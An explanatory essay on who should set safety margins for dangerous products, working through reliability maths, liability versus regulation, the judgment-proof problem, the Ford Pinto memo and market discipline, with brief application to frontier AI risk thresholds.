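# Who should decide how safe is safe enough: regulators, manufacturers and acceptable risk

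## What a safety margin is, and why someone has to choose it

A safety margin is the gap between what a product's makers expect it to face and the point at which it fails or becomes too dangerous. A footbridge that carries ten tonnes on its busiest day might have beams that would hold twenty. Every dangerous product has a margin, and somebody chose it, if only by default. For aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines, a public authority usually makes the final decision on how large the margin must be. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) still largely decide for themselves. Whether they should is largely part of an older question about who should choose the margin for any dangerous product.

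Safety margins are also used outside engineering. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) begins with a driver who keeps three seconds behind the car in front. To set a reference dose for people, toxicologists find the largest dose that did no observable harm to laboratory animals. They commonly divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than mice, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the dose for mice is 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the reference dose for people is 1 milligram per kilogram.

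### The vocabulary

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken wrist is a smaller risk than a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. This definition is close to the one in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write product standards.

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that the decision-maker is willing to leave in place, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it. Traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain around 1990, and people kept using the roads. This example comes from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the licensing authority for Britain's nuclear plants, wrote for the general public. HSE distinguishes "acceptable" from "tolerable" risk. People take an acceptable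 risk pretty much as it is, but they put up with a tolerable one for some benefit and expect someone to keep reducing it. ISO/IEC treat the two words as synonyms. The difference matters only when one looks at how authorities build their rules.

A risk limit is a stated level of risk that nobody may exceed, such as HSE's ceiling of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for any member of the public near a large industrial plant. Engineers also say "risk acceptance criterion", and AI writers say "risk threshold". *Risk criteria* (2017), a short explainer from the industrial risk consultancy DNV, lists several more terms and describes them as almost interchangeable.

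There are two main kinds of limit, one on risk to a person and one on risk to a community. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular exposed person is killed or hurt, such as the chance that an accident at a chemical works kills someone who lives half a mile away. It covers only exposed people because, as HSE remarks, a national average risk of death from hang-gliding would be meaningless, since most people never go hang-gliding. Societal risk is the frequency of events that each kill many people, such as the 1963 flood over an Italian dam that killed more than 2,000.

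Two plants can pose the same individual risk but differ in how many people a single accident kills. Suppose each plant is near a village of 1,000 people, and each resident has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by it. At the first plant, fatal accidents kill one person at a time, so the village loses one person every thousand years on average. At the second, a fatal accident kills the whole village, and one happens every million years on average. The average number of deaths per year is the same, but hardly anyone would regard the two plants as equally safe.

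### How a margin becomes a probability

If engineers knew exactly what load a beam would bear and exactly how strong it was, the smallest surplus of strength would be enough. They know neither. Loads vary with weather and use, and strength varies with materials and workmanship, so the beam fails whenever an unusually heavy load meets an unusually weak beam. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a set of notes for engineering students, gives the standard way to put a number on this when both quantities follow the familiar bell curve:

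reliability index = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The index is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. Suppose the load on a beam has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the beam's strength has a standard deviation of 20. The denominator of the formula is then √(225 + 400), or 25. Someone still has to choose the beam's mean strength.

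| Mean strength | Reliability index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2 | 2.3% (about 1 in 44) |
| 175 | 3 | 0.13% (about 1 in 740) |
| 200 | 4 | 0.003% (about 1 in 32,000) |

Each row adds 25 units of strength, but the chance of failure falls by a factor of 17 on the first step and more than 40 on the second. A small change in the margin can therefore greatly change the risk. In lecture notes titled *Introduction to Structural Reliability*, Chakraborty points out that two structures with the same factor of safety (strength divided by load) can have different probabilities of failure. An outsider who knows only that factor therefore can't tell how safe the beam is. In the first row, the factor is 1.5. If the manufacturer halves the spread in strength, from 20 to 10, the factor is still 1.5, but the chance of failure drops from 2.3% to about 0.3%.

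The smallest numbers are also the least reliable, because they depend on the far tails of the curves, where there is least data. Replacing the bell curve with the log-normal, a lopsided alternative that the Duke notes also cover, raises the last figure in the table from 0.003% to about 0.005%, even with the same means and spreads. That difference hardly matters for a beam, but for a product with no record of past failures, the estimate can depend mostly on the choice of curve.

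### Why the numbers do not choose

The table does not determine which row counts as safe. As the beam gets stronger, the chance of failure keeps falling but never reaches zero, while the beam gets steadily more expensive. ISO/IEC allow for this remaining risk by defining safety as freedom from risk that is *not tolerable*, so someone has to decide what risk is tolerable before any beam can be called safe.

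One way to pick a row is to minimise total expected cost, which the Duke notes give as the cost of building plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. Suppose each extra 25 units of strength costs $100,000 and a collapse costs $10 million. Going from 150 to 175 avoids about $214,000 of expected loss, so it is worth the money. Going from 175 to 200 avoids only about $13,000, so it is not. If a collapse costs $1 billion instead, going from 175 to 200 avoids about $1.3 million and is well worth the money. The physics and the probabilities are the same in both cases, so the best margin changes only because the cost of a collapse does. If people walk under the beam, that cost includes a figure for their lives.

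Other rules besides minimising cost are also defensible. Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Risk acceptance criteria*, describe three approaches. A utilitarian spends safety money where it benefits society most. An egalitarian holds that nobody should bear more than a certain risk, and spends on the most exposed people even where the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Under the third approach, a product is acceptable if it uses state-of-the-art technology, on the assumption that people will keep accepting the risks they already live with. Engineers following different rules can choose different rows of the same table, and they can't decide which rule to use by measuring loads or strengths.

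The safety margins that engineers routinely settle still depend on value judgements, even when they come out of practice, as the three-second rule and many safety factors in building codes did. Experience shows only how often things went wrong at a given margin, and someone then judged that this was seldom enough. Clausen and Cantwell accordingly read the three-second rule as a blend of facts about brakes and reaction times with a view about how much a quick journey is worth. Formal limits also mix facts with value judgements. Most of them grew out of expert judgement and political compromise, according to Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015), in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, a comparison of criteria across transport and industry. DNV's explainer says that technical advice can guide the numbers but cannot determine them, which seems right.

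### Three jobs

The question of who decides whether a product is safe covers three tasks: estimating the risk, setting the limit, and deciding whether the product meets it. Each task can be done by different people.

In British nuclear regulation, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) described it, the operator of a plant calculated its risks and wrote a safety case, the documented argument that the plant was safe enough. HSE published the principles and limits. Its inspectors judged the safety case, and the operator needed their consent to restart a reactor after a periodic shutdown. HSE regarded weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks as a matter for Parliament and the public.

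American aviation divides the work differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires aircraft designs to meet its safety standards but lets approved manufacturers do some of the certifying, as the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019) explains. The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the agency had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production quality. From September 2025 the FAA let Boeing take turns with FAA inspectors in issuing the certificates, and it later increased Boeing's share. These changes affected who checked the aircraft, but the FAA still set the standard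 that the aircraft had to meet.

This distinction undermines the common argument that companies should decide how safe to make their products because they know them better than any official does. That knowledge is an excellent reason to have a company estimate the risk, and some reason to let it help with the checking. But it is no reason to let the company set the limit, because the limit is not a fact about the product. Officials can make a similar mistake if they assume that having the right to set the limit makes them good at estimating the risk.

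In practice, assessing a risk overlaps with deciding how much risk to accept. Clausen and Cantwell observe that toxicologists treat calculating a reference dose as science, yet define that dose as one "unlikely" to put people at "appreciable" risk, and both words involve a judgement about what is worth worrying about. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the nuclear approach to other industries, acknowledges that the line between assessing a risk and managing it is often very difficult to draw. Estimators who round every doubtful figure towards caution add some margin before anyone consults the limit, but they can also round the other way if they want the product approved.

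For AI, this problem may be the larger worry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that the estimates rest heavily on modelling and expert opinion because there is little data from past incidents. The paper also observes that companies already decide how much risk to accept, but without saying so. In its example, a company that releases a model might thereby accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious person obtains a biological weapon. Developers have mostly written down capability thresholds (levels of ability in a model that call for stronger safeguards), which don't state the accepted level of risk.

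### Four ways of controlling risk

Societies have four main ways to choose a safety margin. The simplest is to leave the choice to the firm, which weighs its costs, its reputation and its conscience. The second is liability, under which the firm still chooses, but a court can make it pay if the product hurts someone. That prospect is supposed to influence the firm's choice. Because liability applies only after the harm, it protects the first people at risk only if the firm expected to have to pay.

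Industry standards move the choice from individual firms to a committee. The ISO/IEC guide, which needed approval from 75% of the national bodies voting, tells committees to design hazards out where they can, guard against those they cannot remove, and rely on warnings last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. The fourth way is prior regulation, in which a public authority sets conditions that a firm must meet before it may build, sell or operate.

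Most real regimes are mixtures. British law makes the operator responsible for safety and requires it to cut risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE publishes guidance on what it considers reasonably practicable, and anyone it prosecutes can expect that guidance to be raised in court. The dispute over who should decide is therefore usually about who has the final say on the limit, and whether they decide before or after harm occurs, rather than whether firms should have any say.

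### The case for regulators, premise by premise

The argument for giving a public authority the final word runs as follows:

1. The limit is a value choice. Evidence about the product informs it but cannot settle it.
2. The firm's interest in safety differs from the public's.
3. Markets and courts do not close the difference.
4. Competition widens it.
5. A public authority chooses better than the firm would, and with more right.

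Therefore a public authority should set the limit.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. The first raises the question without answering it, since firms make value choices too. Haugen and Rausand illustrate the second with a company that counts only its own costs, which are limited by insurance and tax. Such a company will often find few or no safety measures worth buying, whereas an analysis of costs and benefits to society as a whole excludes the effects of insurance and tax. Most economists would object first to the third, because if customers and courts made the firm bear the full cost of the harm, the second premise would be much weaker. The conclusion might still stand even if the fourth were false. HSE seems to have had something like the second and fourth in mind in 2001, when it said that one of its aims was to satisfy the public that industry, "in responding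 to economic pressures", would not be allowed to impose intolerable risks on people.

The fifth premise claims that an authority chooses *better* and that it has more *right* to choose, and these claims need different support. The first is about results, and could be false if the regulator is badly informed or timid. The second depends on who bears the risk. HSE argues for the second in its nuclear document, saying that judgements about tolerability are "not matters for experts alone" but belong to the people who have to live with the risk. Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define limits for AI, though in 2024 they advised companies to start defining them in the meantime.

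## Why the margin that pays best for a firm is thinner than the one that is best for society

A company can take safety seriously and still choose a safety margin that is too thin for everyone else, because some of the costs of its activity fall on people who don't make the decisions. Such a cost is called an externality. The owner of a chemical plant pays for every valve and inspection, but if the plant explodes, the neighbours bear much of the loss. The owner therefore weighs the full cost of safety against only part of its benefit.

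Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic model. It contains a single choice, how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. As with the beam, society does best at the level of spending that minimises total expected cost:

cost of care + (probability of an accident × harm)

A firm that looks only to its own accounts minimises a slightly different sum:

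cost of care + (probability of an accident × the part of the harm it will pay for)

If the firm has to pay for all the harm, its costs are the same as society's, so the margin that is most profitable for it is also the best for society. But if it pays for only part of the harm, it spends too little on safety.

### A plant that can do more harm than its owner can pay for

Suppose a firm owns a plant that can have one kind of accident, which would do $20 billion of harm. If the firm spends nothing on safety, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 per year. Safety comes in units that cost $10 million a year, and with x units the yearly probability is 0.01 × e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. One unit lowers the chance to about 1 in 270, and two units lower it to about 1 in 740. The firm is legally liable for any accident, but it can lose no more than its $2 billion of assets.

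The best margin for society minimises 10x + 200e^(−x), in millions of dollars. The 200 is the expected yearly loss from an accident with a probability of 1 in 100 and a cost of $20 billion. The sum is smallest where a little more safety costs as much as it saves, which happens when 200e^(−x) = 10, or x = 3.0. The firm minimises 10x + 20e^(−x), so it stops at x = 0.7.

| | Society's best choice | The firm's best choice |
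|---|---|---|
| Safety spending per year | $30 million | $7 million |
| Chance of an accident per year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $100 million |
| Part of that harm the firm bears | $1 million | $10 million |
| Spending plus all expected harm | $40 million | $107 million |

When the firm chooses the margin that pays best for it instead of the one that is best for society, it saves $23 million on safety and adds $9 million to its own expected losses, so it comes out $14 million a year ahead. Other people's expected losses rise by $81 million.

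The firm accepts ten times the probability of harm that society would because the harm is ten times the firm's assets. Each unit of safety cuts the probability by the same proportion, so what a unit saves depends on the probability multiplied by the loss. Both society and the firm stop buying safety when that product has fallen to $10 million. Society, which bears the full $20 billion loss, stops at a probability of 1 in 2,000, while the firm, which can lose only its $2 billion in assets, stops at 1 in 200. The ratio doesn't depend on the price of safety or the starting probability, provided that society and the firm both find at least some safety worth buying.

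The figure of ten depends on the curve. If the probability fell as 0.01 ÷ (1 + x), the ratio would be the square root of ten, or about three. The firm's margin would still be thinner, as it would be on any curve where each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. Hardly anyone knows the true curve for a real plant, so the direction of the gap is a much safer conclusion than its size. The example also counts a dollar of harm equally whether it comes from one disaster or a thousand small mishaps, so the public's special dislike of catastrophes does not contribute to the gap. The gap arises entirely because the firm does not bear all the harm.

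Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects safety in general. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm must pay, people with more assets therefore take more care, and those with assets below some level take none. For the plant described above, that level is $1 billion. A firm with less than that would spend nothing on safety, while a firm with $10 billion would choose an accident probability of 1 in 1,000.

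Courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell found that this gives poor firms a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees them from liability. If the court's standard is the $30 million that is best for society, the firm with $2 billion would still rather be negligent, since that costs it only $17 million a year in safety and expected losses. But a firm with about $7.4 billion would comply, even though it could pay for little more than a third of the harm. Strict liability only requires the court to measure the harm, but to set the right standard for negligence it has to work out how much each precaution would have reduced the risk, much as a regulator does before an accident.

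Limited assets also lead firms to run plants that nobody should run. The firm with $2 billion bears only $17 million a year in total, so it will run a plant that is worth $20 million a year to it, even though the plant costs society $107 million. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it has only $100 million to lose.

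Safety rules only partly solve this second problem. If a regulator makes the firm spend $30 million, the firm still bears just $1 million of the remaining $10 million of expected harm. It would then run a plant worth $35 million a year to it, at a cost to society of $40 million. Shavell accordingly thought regulation better at making firms careful than at discouraging activities that aren't worth their risk. (An authority that can refuse a licence altogether has a remedy for that too, if it can tell which plants to refuse.)

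### When to rely on courts, and when on regulators

None of this shows that regulators would do better than courts. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that should determine which does better.

The firm usually knows more about the risk than the regulator does. That favours liability, because a firm facing a possible lawsuit can act on what it knows without first having to convince an official. The regulator can know more when it sees accident reports from a whole industry and each firm sees only its own. Administrative cost also tends to favour liability, because courts have work to do only when someone has been hurt, while inspectors must visit careful firms as well as careless ones.

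The chance that nobody will sue weakens a firm's incentive to be safe in the same way as a lack of assets does, and both favour regulation. Victims may not know what made them ill, or may find out only after the firm has ceased to exist. If the plant's owner had the full $20 billion but only a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay, it would also choose a probability of 1 in 200. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by ten, but the bill would then be $200 billion, which the firm could not pay.

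Shavell concluded that societies had been broadly sensible in leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and directly constraining activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. This seems right for rare and enormous accidents. The larger the possible harm, the less likely it is that any firm could pay for it, and inspecting a few dozen plants costs little compared with that harm.

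The judgment-proof problem depends on the size of the harm relative to the firm's assets, so it can affect large firms too. Shavell observed that a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even a large enterprise. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) note in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that the problem applies particularly to small firms, while many regulated companies are large and have access to insurance, which is a fair point about everyday hazards.

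A rich firm can also escape part of the cost because the law limits what it pays. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes how General Motors (GM) dealt with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the engine's power and sometimes disabling the airbags. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. It did not report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, until 2014. By then GM itself attributed 13 deaths to the switch. At the $9.1 million per life that the Department of Transportation used in its own rules, those deaths represented a loss of $118 million, but the largest fine NHTSA could impose was $35 million. GM also stood to lose money in lawsuits. There is no sign that GM compared the loss with the fine, and Viscusi's complaint is that it seems never to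 have weighed the deaths against the cost of a recall at all.

### Who should write the limit

In many industries, each plant has to meet a fixed risk limit, and nobody calculates the best level of spending for each one. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, examine whether the operator should set this limit, as Norway's petroleum regulations require. They use expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker values each option by its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. They conclude that if an industry is to have such limits, the authorities should set them, because limits set by the industry would not in general serve society as a whole.

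Expected utility theory describes how to choose, given what the chooser values, and the firm and society value different things. If the firm running the plant above set the limit to suit itself, it would choose 1 in 200. It would meet that limit without effort, since it would have chosen the same probability anyway. An authority that counted everyone's losses would set the limit at 1 in 2,000, and the firm would have to spend another $23 million a year to meet it.

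Abrahamsen and Aven state their conclusion only "in general", which allows for firms that bear the whole harm and would therefore set the same limits as society. They also assume that an authority would choose better than the firm, which expected utility theory can't establish.

Aven and Vinnem (2004) proposed managing offshore risk without preset limits, using cost-effectiveness, in a wide sense, to guide decisions. A fixed limit can be wasteful. If each unit of safety cost $20 million at another plant, the best probability there would be 1 in 1,000, and a universal limit of 1 in 2,000 would make its owner overspend. But dropping the limit doesn't close the incentive gap, because somebody still has to decide whose losses count when judging whether a measure is cost-effective. A firm that counted only its own losses would choose the same margin as before.

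### The Ford Pinto

Many people think there is written evidence that Ford reasoned like the firm in the example when it made the Pinto, a small, cheap car that it began to produce in 1970. The car's fuel tank was behind the rear axle and could leak and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because an internal cost-benefit analysis had found that making them sooner would not be profitable.

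A companion page, Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977), reproduced the sums from a Ford memorandum. The savings from a safer fuel system came to $49.5 million, based on avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. In the version that became famous, Ford had worked out that it was cheaper to let people burn and pay their families than to fix the car.

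In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz re-examined the evidence and found that this version was wrong about almost everything except the numbers. Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’* and WardsAuto both summarise his findings. The memo was about fires after rollovers in American vehicles generally, not Pintos hit from behind, and it did not consider lawsuits. Ford wrote it for the regulator, NHTSA, which was considering a new safety rule and itself put a dollar value on a life. A careful reader could have suspected some of this in 1977, because the heading Mother Jones printed above the sums mentions the rollover test, and 12.5 million vehicles is far more than Ford could sell in a year.

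Accounts differ on where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi traces it to the compensation courts typically award to a dead person's estate. The encyclopedia article *Ford Pinto*, which quotes Schwartz at length, traces it to figures NHTSA calculated in 1972. The second account is more plausible, because a company arguing with a regulator about a proposed rule has good reason to use the regulator's numbers.

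So the memo is poor evidence for the incentive gap. Ford's analysts added up deaths, burns and burned cars across the whole country, no matter who would bear the loss, which is the calculation the model assigns to society. But they put a very low value on each life, and that determined the result. If the memo's other estimates were right, the change was worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death. Viscusi would use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If workers get $910 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together get $9.1 million for one expected death. That is about $1.6 million in 1972 dollars. Americans were poorer then, so the right figure for the time was probably lower, but Ford's conclusion would stand only if it was less than half that. The analysis probably did favour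 too thin a margin, but because it used a value of life that seems to have come from a public authority.

A less famous document fits the economists' argument better. In a later case about a death in a Ford Mustang II, a Georgia court quoted an internal memo estimating that fuel-system improvements would cut Ford's profits by $109 million between 1973 and 1976. The memo recommended delaying some of them until 1976 to save $20.9 million in design costs. In this memo, Ford was counting its own money. We can't tell from the quotation, which Viscusi reproduces, what Ford would have done if it had expected to pay for every burn, so even this memo illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

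Schwartz also compared the Pinto with its rivals, and *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on blame and risk in the case, reports his figures. There were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire a year for every million Pintos on the road, against 7.3 for small cars generally. The Pinto's rate of fatal rear-end fires was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars, but its overall death rate in 1975 was 8.7% below the average for its class. These figures are a good answer to the charge that Ford was unusually callous, but they don't answer the economic argument. If every car maker faced the same weak incentives, they would all choose similar margins that were too thin, and comparing their cars with each other would not show that.

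### Could the parties settle it between themselves?

Some economists would reject the argument at an earlier step. Schwartzstein and Shleifer begin from the standard view, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase in 1960, that private contracts and well-designed liability leave very little for regulators to do. The plant's neighbours would gain $81 million a year if it adopted the margin that is best for society, and the firm would lose $14 million. If the neighbours paid the firm, say, $40 million a year to adopt it, both would be better off without any official being involved.

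The arithmetic is sound, but it is hard to imagine the neighbours and the company striking this bargain. If the neighbours are 100,000 households, each would gain $810 a year, and each would do best if the others paid. They would also have to learn that the probability was 1 in 200, and the company they were bargaining with would be best placed to tell them. Many people would also object that nobody should have to pay a company to stop endangering them. Coase's point about efficiency doesn't answer that objection, which is about rights.

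Bargaining is more likely to work when the people at risk are the firm's customers, since they already have a contract with the firm and can pay for safety in the price. Schwartzstein and Shleifer remark that regulation or liability can then often improve matters only if customers misjudge the risk.

### When courts ask for too much

A second objection is that courts sometimes make firms pay more than the harm they did. Jurors in a case like the Pinto's see a person who burned to death and a part that would have cost $11, but not the other 12.5 million vehicles that whoever chose the design had to consider. In 1999 a jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, though the sum later fell to around $1 billion. According to Viscusi, the jurors based their figure on GM's advertising costs and profits, not on the value of preventing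 deaths.

If a firm expects awards like that and can pay them, in the model it chooses too thick a margin. Suppose the owner of the plant had unlimited funds and expected to pay ten times the harm. It would spend $53 million a year and bring the probability down to 1 in 20,000. That costs society $14 million a year more than the best choice, whereas the margin chosen by the firm that could pay only a tenth of the harm costs $67 million more. On these numbers, a society that isn't sure where the best margin lies should prefer one that may be too thick to one that may be too thin.

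That comfort depends on firms responding to heavy awards by making their products safer, and they may not. Viscusi suspects that such verdicts led car makers to stop analysing risks at all. GM told its staff to keep words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" out of their reports. Viscusi calls the connection with litigation a reasonable hypothesis but admits that nobody has established it. If he is right, very large awards can leave a company with a thinner safety margin than it would have chosen if it had analysed the risks.

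A firm can also give up the product altogether, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer's own case for regulation concerns this possibility, not thin margins. In their model, courts that never made mistakes could get firms to take the right precautions without any regulator. Real courts do make mistakes, especially about complicated risks. The best-known Pinto case gives some idea of the problem. Two weeks before it went to the jury, California's Supreme Court had encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. The jury then awarded $125 million in punitive damages (later reduced to $3.5 million), and Schwartz thought this was largely because Ford had weighed safety against cost.

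Suppose a planned plant's design is so safe that further precautions would achieve nothing. Each year the plant would earn its owner $2 million, bring other people benefits worth $10 million and cause an expected $5 million in accident harm, for a net gain to society of $7 million. Under a perfectly accurate negligence rule, the owner would build, because it would have left out no worthwhile precaution and so would pay nothing after an accident. But if courts wrongly found fault half the time, the owner would expect to pay $2.5 million a year, which is more than the plant would earn, so it wouldn't build.

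A regulator can make the plant viable by approving its design as safe in advance, if the law then protects the owner from some or all of the liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that this can be worthwhile even though regulators make mistakes too. Their argument depends on the activity being worth more to society than to the firm, which they think is common. New medicines often benefit patients by more than the manufacturer can charge. Ordinary jobs can also benefit society by more than the firm earns from them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer estimate that a firm that replaces $20,000 of welfare payments with wages creates $5,000 of benefit that it doesn't capture, because raising taxes is itself costly.

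How much protection from damages the firm should get depends on what happens when the regulator wrongly passes an unsafe design. If the product does more good than harm even without the missing precautions, complying with the standard should protect the firm completely. Otherwise, courts should still be able to award reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit some drugs with very large social benefits, but not cars or aircraft.

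This gives a public authority a reason to set the standard even where firms, left to the courts, would be too cautious. But it is hard to reconcile with the judgment-proof problem, which their model deliberately leaves out. The firm with $2 billion already has too little to lose. If compliance also protected it from lawsuits, it would have no financial reason to do more than the regulator required, and the neighbours' safety would depend entirely on whether the regulator had required enough.

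## Whether customers, courts and insurers can hold firms to a safe margin

Besides regulators, customers can penalize an unsafe firm by not buying from it, victims by suing it, and insurers by raising their prices or refusing cover. If these pressures together made the firm bear the whole cost of the harm it might do, the incentive gap would close.

### Customers

Customers have most influence when they can see the danger. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves the user $100 in expected accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer fits the guard even if no court or official requires it. The paper also describes cases in which customers punished a company quickly and severely. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from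 contaminated capsules, and Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an outbreak of E. coli in 1996. Safety can also raise prices and sales. Volvo charges a premium for its cars, and Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting them with parachutes.

Customers react to the dangers they have heard of, which may not be the real ones. Audi's American sales fell by 69% in the late 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, though a government study later attributed the incidents to driver error. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers' reaction will be weak or absent when a harm is small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed.

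The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 what happens when buyers can't see quality at all. His example was used cars, but it works for safety. Suppose a safe heater costs $110 to make and a risky one costs $100. Buyers would pay $150 for a heater they knew to be safe and $120 for one they knew to be risky. If they can't tell them apart, and half the heaters are safe, they will pay up to $135 for either. A manufacturer then gets the same price whichever kind it makes, and saves $10 by making the risky kind. As more manufacturers do this, buyers learn to expect it and offer less, until nobody makes safe heaters, even though a safe one is worth $30 more to the buyer and costs only $10 more. (Akerlof's sellers already owned their cars, and the owners of good ones merely refused to sell at an average price. Manufacturers can change what they make, which is worse.)

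Even customers who can judge quality perfectly may not get the right amount of it. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a seller with market power sets quality to suit the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the deal got slightly worse. Suppose the chainsaw guard costs $25 to add and is worth $40 to the average buyer, but only $15 to the marginal buyer, who uses the saw twice a year. The company can raise the price by only $15 before it starts to lose sales, so it leaves the guard off, and its customers miss out on a net benefit averaging $15 each. If the marginal buyer is instead unusually nervous, the company will make the saw safer than its customers on average would choose.

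Competition ought to help, because a rival can sell guarded saws to the people who want them. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, asks why airlines don't do something similar. In theory, two airlines on the same route would gain by offering different levels of safety at different fares, because they would then compete less on price. In practice, airlines hardly ever mention safety in their advertising, and comparable airlines in the same region usually have indistinguishable safety records. Savage's explanation is that passengers would not notice extra safety and so would not pay for it.

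Airlines still have good reason not to be reckless, because an airline that has a crash loses its aircraft, pays compensation and faces higher insurance premiums. A rational airline would therefore offer at least the level of safety that minimises its own costs. The owner of the $20 billion plant made the same calculation. Customers could push the margin above that level by paying for more safety, but only if they could tell that they were getting it.

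### What a clean record proves

People usually judge a product's safety by experience, but they gain experience of rare disasters too slowly. Suppose a machine has run for 10,000 hours without an accident. If accidents happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of a clean record is e^(−rate × hours). At a rate of 3 accidents per 10,000 hours, this is about 5%. The clean record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000 hours. The true rate could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. To rule out a rate above one in a million hours with the same confidence, the machine would need to run for 3 million hours without an accident, which is about 340 years of running day and night.

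The plant's neighbours are in the same position. Its owner chose a yearly accident probability of 1 in 200, while the best choice for society was 1 in 2,000. The neighbours would need about 600 accident-free years to rule out the higher probability. The chance of a decade without an accident is 95% with the thin margin and 99.5% with the thick one, so the neighbours can learn almost nothing from the plant's record about which margin the owner chose.

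A safety record builds up faster when many identical units are in use. A hundred identical plants would accumulate 600 plant-years of operation in six years, and a million cars of one model can cover 10 billion miles in a year. Polinsky and Shavell think markets work better for widely sold products because the press and regulators notice their problems sooner. Their argument is convincing for a defect that hurts one driver in 100,000 each year, but much less so for a flaw that could make every unit fail on the same day, because a million units that fail together provide little more evidence than one. A redesign also makes part of the old record irrelevant.

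Better information would not help people who aren't a firm's customers, such as a family living beside a chemical works, because they have no purchases to withhold. Polinsky and Shavell therefore think the case for making firms pay for harm to strangers, such as fishermen whose waters an oil spill has polluted, is stronger than the case for making them pay for harm to customers.

### Reputation after an accident

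Fear for its reputation could still discipline a firm, even if customers learn nothing about its safety until the first disaster. Airline crashes are a promising test of this because everyone hears about them. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied nearly all the fatal accidents of American airlines between 1960 and 1985, comparing how many passengers each airline carried with an estimate of how many it would have carried without the crash. They found little or no loss of demand from crashes before the government deregulated fares and routes in the late 1970s, and weak signs of a loss from later ones.

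Researchers have measured how crashes affected airlines' share prices. The fall was statistically significant but small compared with the total cost to society. According to Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, the loss to shareholders averaged $4.5 million. If a crash kills 100 people, this is $45,000 per death, less than a quarter of the $200,000 in Ford's memorandum on fuel systems. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, so the $4.5 million is roughly what the airline's shareholders lost on top of those, mainly through lost custom. Moses and Savage compare it with a temporary loss of demand of about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves little by flying with empty seats, so most of the lost revenue would be lost profit. Perhaps investors doubted that passengers would stay away, and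 the evidence that they did was weak.

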